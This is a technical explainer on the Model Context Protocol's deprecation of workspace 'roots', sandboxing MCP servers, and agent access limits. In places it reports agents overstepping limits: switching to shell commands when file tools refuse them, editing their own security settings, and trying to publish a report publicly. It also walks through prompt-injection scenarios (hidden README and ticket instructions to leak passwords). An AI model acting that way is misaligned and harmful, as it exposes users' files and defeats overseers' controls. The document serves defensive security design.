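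Clients built on the official libraries also differ in when they declare support for roots. The Python library's client does so only if the application supplies a function that returns them. The Go library's client always does, according to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for that library, so a server connected to it may request the list of roots and receive an empty one.

### The case for deprecating roots

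On 14 April 2026, Van Gent proposed deprecating roots, along with sampling and logging, in Specification Enhancement Proposal 2577 (SEP-2577). Contributors at a meeting had identified these three features as having the weakest adoption relative to their complexity. He gave three reasons for deprecating roots.

The first reason was low adoption. The client list supports this for clients. Van Gent also wrote that few servers rely on roots, but gave no count. The widely downloaded reference filesystem server did use them. Low adoption can't be the whole explanation, because the maintainers deprecated sampling but kept elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question. By a hand count of the May list, 17 clients supported sampling at least in part and 16 supported elicitation. Elicitation is newer, introduced in the June 2025 revision, and a server has no obvious way to question the user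 without the host's help.

The second reason was that the meaning of roots was vague. Van Gent thought roots were less useful because servers don't have to respect them. The replacements share this weakness, since a server can ignore a startup argument or a tool parameter just as easily. They are clearer, though, because each server's developer documents what its own arguments do, whereas the handling of roots varies between servers.

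The third and most important reason was that roots overlapped with the simpler means of tool parameters, resource addresses, server configuration and environment variables. At least one major host's documentation doesn't fully support this reason. Claude Code passes the project's path to each local server in an environment variable, `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR`, so a server can find the project without roots. But the variable doesn't change when the user adds or removes directories. In autumn 2026, months after the deprecation, Anthropic still recommended `roots/list` in its documentation for servers that limit their own file access.

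Evidence from neighbouring software is also mixed. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to AI agents, which can use MCP to connect to tools. On 1 June 2026, Agent Client Protocol (2026) announced a stable feature that lets an editor send an agent an ordered list of additional workspace roots, which expand the session's filesystem scope. Its developers were therefore adopting workspace lists while the MCP maintainers were retiring theirs. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, because an agent needs to know the workspace to choose paths, which it can then pass to its tools.

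The Python library's documentation describes a "deeper problem" that Van Gent's proposal doesn't mention. Roots required a server to send a request to the client, and the maintainers were removing requests in that direction to make the protocol stateless. Keeping roots would have required a new message pattern, which was probably hard to justify for a feature with few users.

Van Gent considered moving the three features into extensions, which are optional additions to the protocol. Under MCP's rules, software must behave as if an extension doesn't exist unless the other side offers it. Adding that logic to existing libraries, across several protocol revisions, would have been complex and error-prone. He rejected immediate removal because people still used the features and would have had to rewrite working software at once.

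### When removal can happen

Van Gent expected the deprecation of roots to take effect in June 2026, but the deprecation period began when the revision came out on 28 July. According to *Deprecated Features*, the Model Context Protocol's official register, roots can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

That date follows from a policy proposed three days after Van Gent's. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) set a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal. Earlier removals followed no fixed rule. For example, the maintainers added message batching in March 2025 and removed it in the next revision, three months later, without a deprecation period.

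Under the policy, the core maintainers decide whether to remove a deprecated feature while preparing a release, and they can leave it deprecated for much longer than a year. A new proposal can also restore the feature if it documents what has changed. The maintainers can shorten the wait before removal to as little as 90 days, but only if the feature has a vulnerability with no other remedy and either a published advisory or known attacks. Roots don't seem to come close to meeting those conditions.

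Even after roots are removed from the protocol, a client and server that both use an older revision can keep exchanging them if their libraries support that revision. Library developers decide how long to support old revisions.

### What libraries and clients have done since

The policy requires the most fully supported official libraries to mark deprecated functions in their next release, and recommends a warning when a program uses one. The Python library does both. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, in the library's documentation, explains that its developers chose a type of warning that Python displays by default because the usual type is hidden in most code, so it can go unnoticed for years.

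When a Python server requests roots on a connection that uses the 2025-11-25 revision or earlier, the request works but prints a deprecation warning. On a 2026-07-28 connection, the request prints the warning and fails, so the developer has to pass paths another way or request roots inside a tool result. If a Python client tries to announce a change of roots on a 2026-07-28 connection, the library drops the message without raising an error.

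Some independent libraries may drop roots sooner than the protocol does. The developers of mcpkit, a Go toolkit, kept roots working in version 0.3 but planned to remove them in 0.4, according to the project's *SEP-2577 Deprecations*.

The change reached users slowly. In August 2026, Zuplo, an API gateway vendor, found that only two of the 22 clients and libraries it tracked had published support for the new revision, and both were developer tools. Claude Code had added support by late October. Many connections therefore probably still use an older revision, where roots work as before, and server developers can't assume either the old or the new behaviour.

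### Whether roots leak useful information

Van Gent saw the deprecation as a security gain. He thought a server might use the paths in roots to attempt directory traversal or reach files outside the intended boundaries. Whether he was right depends on where the server runs.

The argument is weak for a local server. The server can already list the user's home folder, so a root adds only which project is current, and the server often gets that from a startup argument or environment variable anyway. Directory traversal would not help it either, because that technique gets a path past another program's check, and here the server does the checking.

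A root such as `file:///home/ana/clients/acme-merger` gives a remote server new information, because it reveals a username, a customer and perhaps a confidential deal, though the server still can't open the folder. When modelcontextprotocol.info connected Claude Code to a test server over HTTP, the transport that remote servers use, Claude Code declared the roots capability, which means that a server may request the list. The test server ran on the same machine and didn't request it.

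A hostile remote server could also return text telling the model to read a file under that path through the local filesystem server and send back the contents. Knowing the exact path makes the instruction a little more reliable, but the attacker hardly needs it, because the model can get the list of allowed directories from the filesystem server.

The recommended replacement for roots can leak the same path, because a hostile server can offer a tool with a required parameter called `working_directory`, which the model will probably fill in. The user may at least see the path if the host shows arguments before each call. With roots, the protocol only recommends that hosts ask for consent before exposing them. Hosts could have prevented most of the leak through roots without changing the protocol, by not declaring roots to remote servers.

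Van Gent also wrote that deprecation introduces no new security concerns, which seems too optimistic. With a client on the new revision, the reference filesystem server ignores roots and allows every directory named at startup, which may be much more than the open project. Deprecation slightly improves privacy with remote servers but removes a narrower limit on what the model can access through some local ones. For most users of coding tools, the loss probably matters more.

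### Who names the directory

The replacements differ mainly in who chooses the directory:

| Means | Who names the directory | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The host, usually from the user's open folder | During the session |
| Tool parameter | The model | On every call |
| Startup argument | The operator | When the server restarts |
| Environment variable | The host or the operator | When the server restarts |
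| Resource address | The server that lists it, or the user who selects it | Whenever the server offers it or the user selects it |

A tool parameter is the easiest replacement to adopt, since every client on the May list supports tools. The model can also name a different folder in each call as the work moves. But the parameter doesn't limit which folders the model can name. If hidden instructions in a README cause the model to search `/home/user`, the parameter will contain `/home/user`. It replaces roots as a way to indicate where a server should look, but something else has to restrict the model.

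Server configuration can set a limit outside the model's control, because the model doesn't write the command line. However, the limit doesn't follow the user from project to project. Each host has its own partial remedy. Visual Studio Code can insert the open folder into a startup argument, while Claude Code sets an environment variable inside the server's process. An operator who writes `${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR:-.}` as a startup argument in the project's configuration file will normally get the fallback value `.`, meaning the current folder, because Claude Code expands the argument in its own environment, where the variable isn't set. A developer who supports several hosts now has to handle each of these conventions, which one `roots/list` request used to cover.

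Resource addresses suit servers that offer the data themselves. A server might list `file:///home/user/repos/frontend` as a resource, which the user could attach to the conversation, making the choice visible and deliberate. However, fewer than half of the clients on the May list support resources. In Copilot sessions in Visual Studio Code, resources from directly connected servers don't automatically appear in the editor's resource browser, and the documentation advises returning content from a tool when the agent needs it.

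For most local servers, the best combination is a startup list that sets the outer limit and a tool parameter that selects a folder inside it. One drawback is that the model chooses the project within that list, whereas with roots the host did.

### Moving a code-search tool off roots

Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Ruby library includes a tool that searches files within the client's roots. A similar tool for finding code, written for the 2025-11-25 revision, might work like this:

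```
search_code(query):
    roots = send roots/list to the client
    for each root:
        search every file under the root for query
```

The model supplies only the text to find. If the user has `frontend` and `backend` open, one call searches both.

In the new version, the model also supplies a directory. The server describes the tool to the model like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_code",
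  "description": "Search the files under one directory for a piece of text.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string" },
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Absolute path of the directory to search"
      }
    },
    "required": ["query", "path"]
  }
}
```

The operator starts the server with `/home/user/repos`, and the server checks each call against that list:

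```
at startup:
    allowed = directories from the command line

search_code(query, path):
    folder = absolute form of path, with every symbolic link followed
    if folder is not inside a directory in allowed:
        return an error that names the allowed directories
    for each file under folder:
        real = the file's path, with every symbolic link followed
        if real is inside a directory in allowed:
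            search real for query
```

To find `loginUser` in both repositories, the model now makes two calls, or one call on `/home/user/repos`, which also searches every other project there. It needs the paths first. A coding agent's conversation usually includes its working directory, but a chat program's may not, and then the model will guess or ask the user. An error that names the allowed directories lets the model correct a wrong guess.

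The server still has to get several details right:

- It must compare whole path components, which the reference server once failed to do.
- It must check each file it finds as well as the starting folder, since either may be a symbolic link.
- If it hands the search to a separate program such as `grep`, it must guard against queries that begin with a hyphen, as the git server failed to do.
- If the startup list is empty, it must refuse every path. Falling back to the folder its process runs in could open the whole home folder.

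Making `path` a required parameter will break any script that calls the tool with only a query. The model should adapt, because it receives the tool's new description. A developer who wants to keep old scripts working can make `path` optional and have the tool search the whole startup list when it is omitted, though those searches will be broader.

The new version is also weaker because it can search folders the user hasn't opened. Suppose a README in `frontend` contains hidden instructions to search `/home/user/repos/payroll` for passwords. The old tool would not have searched that folder unless the user had opened it, but the new one allows the search because `payroll` is covered by the startup list. An operator can avoid this by listing only the repositories in use, or by running a separate copy of the server for each project.

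While older clients remain common, the server can keep some of the old protection. If a client on the 2025-11-25 revision declares roots, the server can request them and search only their overlap with the startup list, as the reference server does with `--confine-roots`. If the client doesn't declare roots, the server uses the startup list alone. The developer can delete the code that handles roots once the server's library no longer supports the older revisions.

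## Confining a tool server with the operating system

The rewritten code-search tool still checks its own paths, so the limit can fail if the code has a bug or its author is dishonest. An operating-system sandbox enforces the limit outside the server. The kernel carries out every file operation and blocks any that the sandbox forbids, even if the server is buggy or malicious.

### Mounts, kernel rules and accounts

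Suppose a filesystem server should be able to change files in `/home/user/repos/frontend`, read files in `/home/user/notes` and access none of the user's other files. Five mechanisms can enforce these limits.

A container is a process or group of processes that the kernel gives its own view of the filesystem, the network and other processes. Docker, the most common container program, fills the container's filesystem with files from a packaged image. A bind mount makes one folder from the user's machine available at a chosen path in the container. The user's other folders don't exist there, so an attempt to open `/home/user/taxes/2025.txt` fails with a "file not found" error.

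On Linux, bubblewrap uses the kernel feature behind that private view, the mount namespace, without an image or a background service. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the manual page for the command, a new sandbox starts with a completely empty filesystem, and each option adds something to it. In simplified form:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
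      --proc /proc --dev /dev \
      --bind /home/user/repos/frontend /home/user/repos/frontend \
      --ro-bind /home/user/notes /home/user/notes \
      --unshare-all \
      mcp-server-filesystem /home/user/repos/frontend /home/user/notes
```

`--bind` makes a folder writable and `--ro-bind` makes it read-only. `--unshare-all` cuts the server off from the network, among other things. The client can still reach it, because stdio messages travel over streams that the server inherits from the program that launched it.

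Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access without administrator privileges. A launcher lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading, writing and deleting files, and adds rules that allow some of them within particular folders. It then applies the rules to itself and starts the server, which inherits them. The kernel denies every listed action that no rule allows. A server can also apply Landlock to itself, but a hostile one could skip this step, so the launcher has to do it for the boundary to count as enforced.

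*Landlock* (Salaün, 2025), the kernel's guide to the feature, lists system calls that Landlock could not yet restrict, including `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes permissions. A confined server could therefore learn that a tax return exists without being able to read it. Landlock's rules also apply only to the thread that applies them and to the threads and processes it later creates. Node.js does most file work on a pool of background threads, so a Node server that restricted itself after some of those threads had started could leave them unrestricted.

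Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. A launcher starts the server under a profile that allows or denies operations by path or network destination, and the kernel checks each operation as it happens. Seatbelt resolves symbolic links before it matches paths, so a profile has to name real locations. For example, a rule that names `/tmp` instead of `/private/tmp` has no effect.

The oldest mechanism is a separate user account. If the server runs under an account called `mcp` instead of the user's own, ordinary file permissions keep it out of the user's private files. The user can grant that account access to `frontend` and `notes` through the folders' permissions. A separate account doesn't limit network access, and the server can still read files that the user has left readable by everyone. Setting a custom user ID inside bubblewrap doesn't give the same protection, because outside the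 sandbox the process normally still counts as the original user.

The mechanisms differ most in whether the limit can change later:

| Mechanism | When the limit is set | Can it widen while the server runs? | Can it narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker bind mounts | When Docker creates the container | Not through Docker's own commands | Not through Docker's own commands |
| bubblewrap | At launch, from the command line | No | No |
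| Landlock | Usually just before the server starts | No | Yes, permanently |
| Seatbelt | At launch, from the profile | No | No |
| Separate account | Whenever someone changes the files' permissions | Yes | Yes, except for files already open |

### The README's Docker example

The December 2025 README on Glama includes a Docker configuration for the reference filesystem server, with one directory mounted writable and another read-only. With the folders from the example above, it becomes:

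```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": [
        "run", "-i", "--rm",
        "--mount", "type=bind,src=/home/user/repos/frontend,dst=/projects/frontend",
        "--mount", "type=bind,src=/home/user/notes,dst=/projects/notes,ro",
        "mcp/filesystem", "/projects"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The client runs `docker` where it would otherwise run `npx`. The `-i` flag keeps the input stream open for MCP messages, and `--rm` deletes the container when the server exits. In each mount, `src` is the folder on the user's machine and `dst` is its path in the container. `ro` makes the notes read-only. The final argument, `/projects`, is passed to the server as its startup directory.

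There are now two checks on each file, one in the server and one in the kernel:

| Attempt | Server's path check | Kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes `/projects/frontend/README.md` | Allows | Allows | The file changes on the user's disk |
| Model reads `/projects/notes/todo.txt` | Allows | Allows | The model gets the text |
| Model writes `/projects/notes/todo.txt` | Allows | Refuses, because the mount is read-only | An error |
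| Model reads `/home/user/.ssh/id_rsa` | Refuses | Never receives the request | An error |
| Server's own code opens `/home/user/.ssh/id_rsa` | Doesn't run | Finds no such file | An error |

The last attempt is the one roots can't stop. The `ro` option also specifies read-only access, which a root has no field for.

The example doesn't restrict network access, which Docker gives containers by default, so a hostile version of the server could send the notes and the source code anywhere. Adding `--network none` to the arguments shouldn't stop this server from working, since its code is already in the image and it communicates over stdio.

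### Host paths that don't exist in the container

A client on revision 2025-11-25 or earlier that supports roots will still declare `file:///home/user/repos/frontend`. That is the right address on the user's machine, but in the container the folder is `/projects/frontend`. In the February 2026 source, the reference server discards this root, as it does any root it can't resolve, and keeps the startup list.

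In the example, this does little harm, because the startup list covers exactly the two mounts. But if the operator had mounted all of `/home/user/repos`, expecting roots to narrow access to the open project, the server would discard each root and the model could edit every repository. `--confine-roots` wouldn't help, since according to the newer README an invalid first list also leaves the startup directories in force. The mismatch also affects the model. If the conversation contains the host path `/home/user/repos/frontend/README.md`, the model will probably try it, get a refusal, and then have to find the file's path in the container.

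On Linux and macOS, the operator can avoid the mismatch by mounting each folder at the same path in the container as on the host (`dst` equal to `src`) and passing those paths to the server instead of `/projects`. The server can then resolve the client's roots. This also removes most of the danger of letting roots replace the operator's directories. If a client declares `/home/user` as a root, the server accepts it, but inside the container that folder holds only what the operator mounted. The method fails for a Windows path such as `C:\Users\ana\project`, which has no counterpart in a Linux container.

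The README's Docker configuration for Visual Studio Code mounts `${workspaceFolder}` at `/projects/workspace`, so the container gets the right project without using roots. If the user opens another project, the container no longer has the right one.

### Why changing roots and fixed sandboxes fit badly

Roots can change during a session, but a container that the host launched earlier keeps its original mounts. If the user adds `backend`, the server may put it on the allowed list and then fail to open anything in it. If the user closes `frontend`, a server that respects roots stops using it, but the sandbox would still let a malicious server read it.

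Landlock can follow a removal but not an addition. Each time a process applies a new set of rules, the kernel stacks it on the earlier sets and allows an action only if every set grants it:

1. At launch, the rules grant `frontend` and `backend`.
2. The user closes `frontend`, and the server applies a second set that grants only `backend`. It can now open only `backend`.
3. The user reopens `frontend`, and the server applies a third set that grants both. It still can open only `backend`, because the second set remains.

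Salaün says Landlock deliberately lets a process add restrictions but never remove them, because otherwise a compromised program could undo its own sandbox. This makes Landlock a poor match for a user who moves back and forth between projects.

One workaround is to restart the server with new mounts. The host knows which folders are open and launches the server, so it can set the mounts itself without declaring a root. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) started five MCP servers in Docker containers, and each was ready in between about 0.2 and 1 second, not counting package downloads. However, restarting ends any call in progress and loses whatever the server held in memory.

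A host can also mount folders on demand. On Linux, the operator can give the container an initially empty directory whose later mounts pass through from the host machine. When the user opens `backend`, a helper program outside the container mounts it inside that directory, and it becomes available to the running server. When the user closes it, the helper unmounts it, which can fail while the server has a file open there. Mounting normally takes administrator rights, so the user has to trust the helper. The helper should also give the server the path as it appears inside the container.

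The third option is a broker, a small program outside the sandbox that opens files for the server. Landlock checks permission when a process opens a file, not at each later read, and one process can pass an open file descriptor to another. The server can therefore run with no direct access to the user's folders. It requests each file from the broker, which checks the current roots, opens the file beneath one of them (with `openat2`, for example) and passes back the descriptor. Adding or removing a root only changes which requests the broker accepts, and the server keeps any descriptor it already has. The drawback is that the server's code must request files this way, and the reference server opens them itself by path.

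*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) has the kernel pause certain system calls and hand them to a supervisor, so the sandboxed program doesn't need to be changed. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination address once, checks its own copy and makes the connection on the program's behalf. This prevents another thread from swapping the address after the check, the same kind of race that affects path checks. Sandlock doesn't solve the problem with roots, however, because it leaves path rules to Landlock, and the live updates it describes tighten the policy.

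Restarting seems the best of the three options for most hosts. It works with unmodified servers and needs no privileged helper, and users don't usually change projects many times an hour.

### Which hosts sandbox their servers

Documentation from 2026 shows that the main desktop hosts can sandbox a local MCP server but leave the choice to the user.

In Visual Studio Code, a user can set `sandboxEnabled` to `true` for an individual stdio server, on macOS and Linux only. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the setting works only in the editor's own configuration format, not in the portable files that Copilot sessions read directly. The user can grant write access to folders and network access to named domains. For reads, the user can only set deny rules, which implies that a sandboxed server can read everything the user hasn't excluded. The documentation's example denies `.ssh`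 but would leave the tax folder readable, so in that setup keeping files private depends largely on the list of allowed domains.

Turning on the sandbox also makes the editor approve tool calls automatically, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. This is questionable because the sandbox stops the server from writing outside the workspace but can't distinguish a useful edit inside it from one prompted by a hidden instruction. A user who had to confirm each call might catch the unwanted edit.

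Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, but Anthropic states that MCP servers still run directly on the host, so a user who turns the sandbox on may be less protected than they think. The user can confine the servers by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, or by using the sandbox runtime, a separate package that Anthropic labels a beta research preview. The runtime can wrap either Claude Code or a single server, and it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Gradion AI's *Use sandbox mode* describes the same runtime as an option for MCP servers in Freeact, the company's agent.

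Other tools make a similar distinction between commands and servers. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes an experimental sandbox for shell commands, which uses restricted tokens on Windows. Kilo, a coding agent, warns that its MCP permissions control tool calls but not the startup of local servers, and advises users to enable only servers they trust.

Defaults are stricter for automated jobs. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* describes agentic workflows in which the agent runs in a sandbox that filters network traffic by default, with an MCP gateway that users can't disable. The gateway handles the calls that pass through it, but it doesn't limit what a server's process opens.

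### Research on access control for MCP servers

AgentBound uses a manifest, modelled on the permission lists of Android apps, to declare the kinds of access a server needs, such as reading files or making network connections. Its enforcement program, AgentBox, runs the unmodified server in a Docker container with only that access. The manifest leaves the choice of folders to the user, who supplies a specific directory, read-only or writable, when the server starts and approves it again if it differs next time.

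Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote them. The paper reports that the servers' developers judged 80.9% of the manifests correct, but 74% of the 96 projects contacted didn't respond, and the percentages work out to about 17 acceptances and four rejections. The team also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions agreed on 96.5% of individual entries. Many of those agreements are cases where both versions left an entry out, because most servers lack most capabilities. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Neither measure covers the choice of directory, which is the part that roots address.

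The security tests used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and a home-made server that steals SSH keys. With network access blocked, the home-made server could read the key but not send it. With the filesystem restricted as well, it couldn't read the key. AgentBox stopped the attacks in nine of the other 14 servers, one of them only in part. It missed five, including an SQL injection into a database the server was supposed to use and a tool description containing instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. All five attacks either stayed within the server's legitimate access or acted only on the model.

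The container added between roughly 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's startup, depending on the server and machine, and well under a millisecond to an average file or network operation afterwards. These delays are small compared with the time a model takes to respond. However, AgentBox installs the server's package inside the container before it closes the network, and packages can run code during installation, so a hostile package might briefly have access to both the mounted folders and an open connection.

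Wang and Zheng's measurements suggest that the sandbox needn't add even that much. They measured startup times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and similar tools, and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. These are preliminary figures from Sandlock's developers on one workstation. An MCP server usually starts once per session, so the difference matters mainly to a host that restarts servers when folders change. Even then, the server often takes longer to start than the sandbox. Some servers in the AgentBound tests took over half a second to start without a container.

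Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, used a sandbox to test whether flaws in real servers were containable. From a catalogue of 21,097 MCP servers, they got 4,806 to run and list their tools, then searched for tools that an attacker could steer to files outside their purpose. For each candidate, a language model and a source scan produced a policy, usually write access to the working folder and read access to the program's libraries. The team planted fake credentials outside that area and ran three tests:

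- Without a sandbox, the malicious call had to return the fake credentials.
- Under a Seatbelt sandbox with the inferred policy, an ordinary call had to work.
- Under the same sandbox, the malicious call had to fail to return the credentials.

The study confirmed 150 flaws, a few of them through evidence other than the text of the credentials. In 38 of them, the attack got past a path check the developer had written. The tests included the git server's `git_add` flaw. With the sandbox on, the staging and diff that had exposed the outside file failed with a permission error.

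The evidence is narrower than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that such isolation reliably contains the flaws without disrupting normal use. A flaw counted as confirmed only if it passed all three tests, so the 150 confirmed flaws can't be used to estimate how often a sandbox breaks a server or fails to contain one. A single successful call is also weak evidence that a tool will keep working over extended use. The team acknowledges that it didn't measure the accuracy of the inferred policies.

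Their proposed protocol change would give each tool an `fs_scope` field listing the files it needs, which the client would show to the user and enforce. With roots, by contrast, the client supplies the scope and the server enforces it. Per-tool scopes are hard to enforce because one server process usually provides several tools. Unless the host starts a separate process for each tool, the sandbox has to allow access to every file that any of them needs.

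*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs tools compiled to WebAssembly, a portable program format. These tools can open only the directories that the runtime grants them, in this case one data directory. Most existing servers are native programs, and for those the paper recommends adding Docker or bubblewrap. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) checks each operation when it is about to run, against the caller, the actual resource and what the user has authorised. This can refuse a harmful call to a permitted server, which a container can't do. Its tests with live models and third-party MCP servers showed that strict grants can block legitimate variations in a call's arguments, and that no grant of this kind can detect a secret sent as ordinary text to an approved destination.

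### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox enforces only the list of paths it is given, so a mount that is too broad exposes files the server shouldn't reach, just as a root that is too broad does even when the path check is correct. Mounting `/home/user` into a container, for example, lets the server read every private key stored there.

A confined server can affect programs outside its sandbox even through a narrow writable mount. A repository may contain Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, or a `.mcp.json` file that lists the servers the host should start. If the server changes one of these, the user's own programs may later run the new version with full access. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to such files at the top level of the project. On macOS the block also covers repositories created during the session. On Linux the runtime builds its list of blocked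 files at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks folder of a repository that the server clones later.

Most servers need some network access, which leaves another gap. Landlock's network rules in the 2025 guide cover only TCP port numbers, so a rule that permits port 443 permits secure web connections to any machine. Docker and proxy-based sandboxes can restrict traffic to named hosts, but an attacker may also use a permitted host. Wang and Zheng point out that a program allowed to reach a model provider's address can also reach an attacker's service behind it, so they filter by URL and request type. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets the supervisor read its messages. File contents also leave by the approved route, because whatever the server returns goes to the MCP host and normally on to the model's provider.

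A server confined by a container, bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt shares a kernel with the programs around it, so a kernel flaw may let a hostile server escape. Bühler and colleagues also have to trust Docker and the language runtimes. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape considerably harder, and Docker on macOS and Windows already runs Linux containers inside one. The shared kernel is a minor concern for a vetted server with ordinary bugs, but a virtual machine is worth the extra overhead for code from an unknown author.

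Setting all this up is probably the most common obstacle. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) would require every server to run in a container or virtual machine, with read-only files by default, an approved list of network addresses and none of the host's credentials. Since about 80% of the servers in the AgentBound sample read environment variables, often for a service's key, someone has to work out which variables each server needs and pass them in. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes kernel security policies as complex and error-prone to write, and calls for tools that generate and test them.

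Mistakes in a sandbox's configuration aren't always visible. The bubblewrap project warns that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the caller chooses. If the settings file for Anthropic's runtime is missing, the runtime still starts with strict defaults, so a clean start doesn't prove that it loaded the user's rules. The simplest test is to have the confined server try to read a harmless file that the sandbox should block, using a tool that doesn't check paths itself, so that any refusal comes from the sandbox.

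## What a workspace boundary means for an agent with many tools

A sandbox around one server doesn't limit any other tool. An agent, a model that chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools until it finishes a task, usually has several tools. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all of its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. How much a root limits an agent therefore depends on what other tools the agent has.

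### An agent's reach is the union of its tools

An agent can read every file that at least one of its tools can read. If its tools can read the sets of files R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ, the agent can read their union:

R = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

The same applies to the files the agent can change. Restricting one tool puts a file out of the agent's reach only if no other tool can reach it. A root that keeps the filesystem server inside `frontend` doesn't reduce the set of files the agent can reach if the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

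Roots would still help if agents preferred the narrower tool, but the evidence suggests they often don't. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Agents also switch tools after a refusal. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the rules on the agent's file tools failed to cover its shell commands. Some agents that were refused a file by the file-reading tool read it with a shell command instead.

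### Four tools and 60,000 files

Suppose a user's account holds 60,000 files: 2,000 in `frontend`, 18,000 in nine other repositories, and 40,000 elsewhere, including tax returns and private keys. All the numbers in this example are invented. The host declares `frontend` as the only root, and the agent has four sources of tools:

- The filesystem server follows the root, so it reads and writes the 2,000 files in `frontend`.
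- The git server ignores roots. It works in all ten repositories, which hold 20,000 files, and can push changes to the company's git host.
- The shell tool is part of the host and runs commands as the user. It can reach all 60,000 files and any internet address.
- The remote ticketing server can't open any of the user's files. It lets the model read and edit 500 support tickets, and it receives whatever text the model writes in them.

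Roots alone limit only one of the agent's four tools. The agent can still read and change all 60,000 files, because the shell can, and it can send any file anywhere. (The three local tools' totals add up to 82,000 because some files are counted more than once.)

The host now launches the filesystem and git servers in sandboxes that contain only `frontend`, and lets the git server contact only the git host. The user can't sandbox the ticketing server, which runs on another company's machines. The sandboxes stop a hostile git server from reading the tax returns on its own. They don't affect the shell, which isn't an MCP server, so the agent can still read, change and send all 60,000 files. The agent's access shrinks only if the user also confines the shell to `frontend` and cuts off its network access.

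The whole agent process, including the host, the shell and both local servers, now runs inside one sandbox. The sandbox contains `frontend`, which these programs can change, and 40 of the agent's own settings and login files, which they can only read. The sandbox allows connections to the git host, the ticketing service and the company that runs the model.

| Arrangement | Files the agent can read | Files it can change | Where it can send them |
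|---|---|---|---|
| Roots alone | 60,000 | 60,000 | Any internet address |
| Local servers sandboxed, shell not | 60,000 | 60,000 | Any internet address |
| Local servers and shell sandboxed separately | 2,000 | 2,000 | The git host and the ticketing service |
| Whole agent process sandboxed | 2,040 | 2,000 | The git host and the ticketing service |

The table leaves out the model's provider, which in every arrangement normally receives whatever the model reads. All four arrangements also let the agent read and edit the 500 tickets, because a sandbox on the user's machine doesn't cover data stored elsewhere.

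Sandboxing the whole process is more robust because any local tool the user adds later starts inside the same limits. With separate sandboxes, one forgotten tool brings the total back to 60,000. But every program in a single sandbox can access everything in it, so the shell could, for example, read the login key that the git server uses. Users who can manage it should do both, with one sandbox around the agent and narrower ones around the servers they trust least.

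### Why file limits don't keep data private

Even in the most restrictive rows of the table, the agent can send every file it can read to two outside services, because the model can copy a file's text into a call to another tool. Limiting file access reduces what can leak, but not the number of places it can go. If the user also connects a chat service, the agent can send the same files to a third service, even though its file access hasn't changed.

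Suppose a customer submits a ticket with hidden instructions to paste the project's password file into the reply. The file is inside `frontend` and the agent is supposed to reply to tickets, so neither the file limits nor the network rules prevent the leak. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents as security-critical when they process untrusted content and have tools that can cause serious consequences, and this agent meets both conditions.

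Data can also leak without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A limit on file access would not have helped, because the agent was allowed to read the report.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for agents has to apply at several levels:

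- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it selected
- the arguments it passes
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- how much authority a sub-agent inherits.

A root applies only to the paths that some tools accept as arguments. In the ticketing example, the easiest protection is to move the password file out of `frontend`, or to answer customers' tickets in a separate session with no file tools. Checking the text of each reply is less reliable, since the model can reword or encode a secret.

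### Settings that define the limits

An agent that can edit its own limits can extend its reach beyond the union. In the example with roots alone, the 60,000 files include the host's configuration. The agent could add `/home/user` to the filesystem server's startup arguments or turn off approval prompts, and either change would take effect by the next start.

Confining an agent to a project can still leave settings files inside that project, such as `.mcp.json`, exposed. Zhong and colleagues found three reports in which agents with free access to the project changed the editor's security settings.

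*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows. Its coding agents can edit the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they need the user's approval to write elsewhere in the home folder, because an unapproved write to the agent's configuration could change its permissions. Claude Code's automated check also has a rule against the agent changing its own permission settings, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

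Both protections rely on the host detecting the write, which is harder when a script makes it. Having the operating system make the files read-only is safer, which is why the agent in the example can read its 40 settings and login files but can't change them.

### Agents that left their folder

In most of the documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the agent damaged files outside the workspace through a shell command that ran with the user's permissions.

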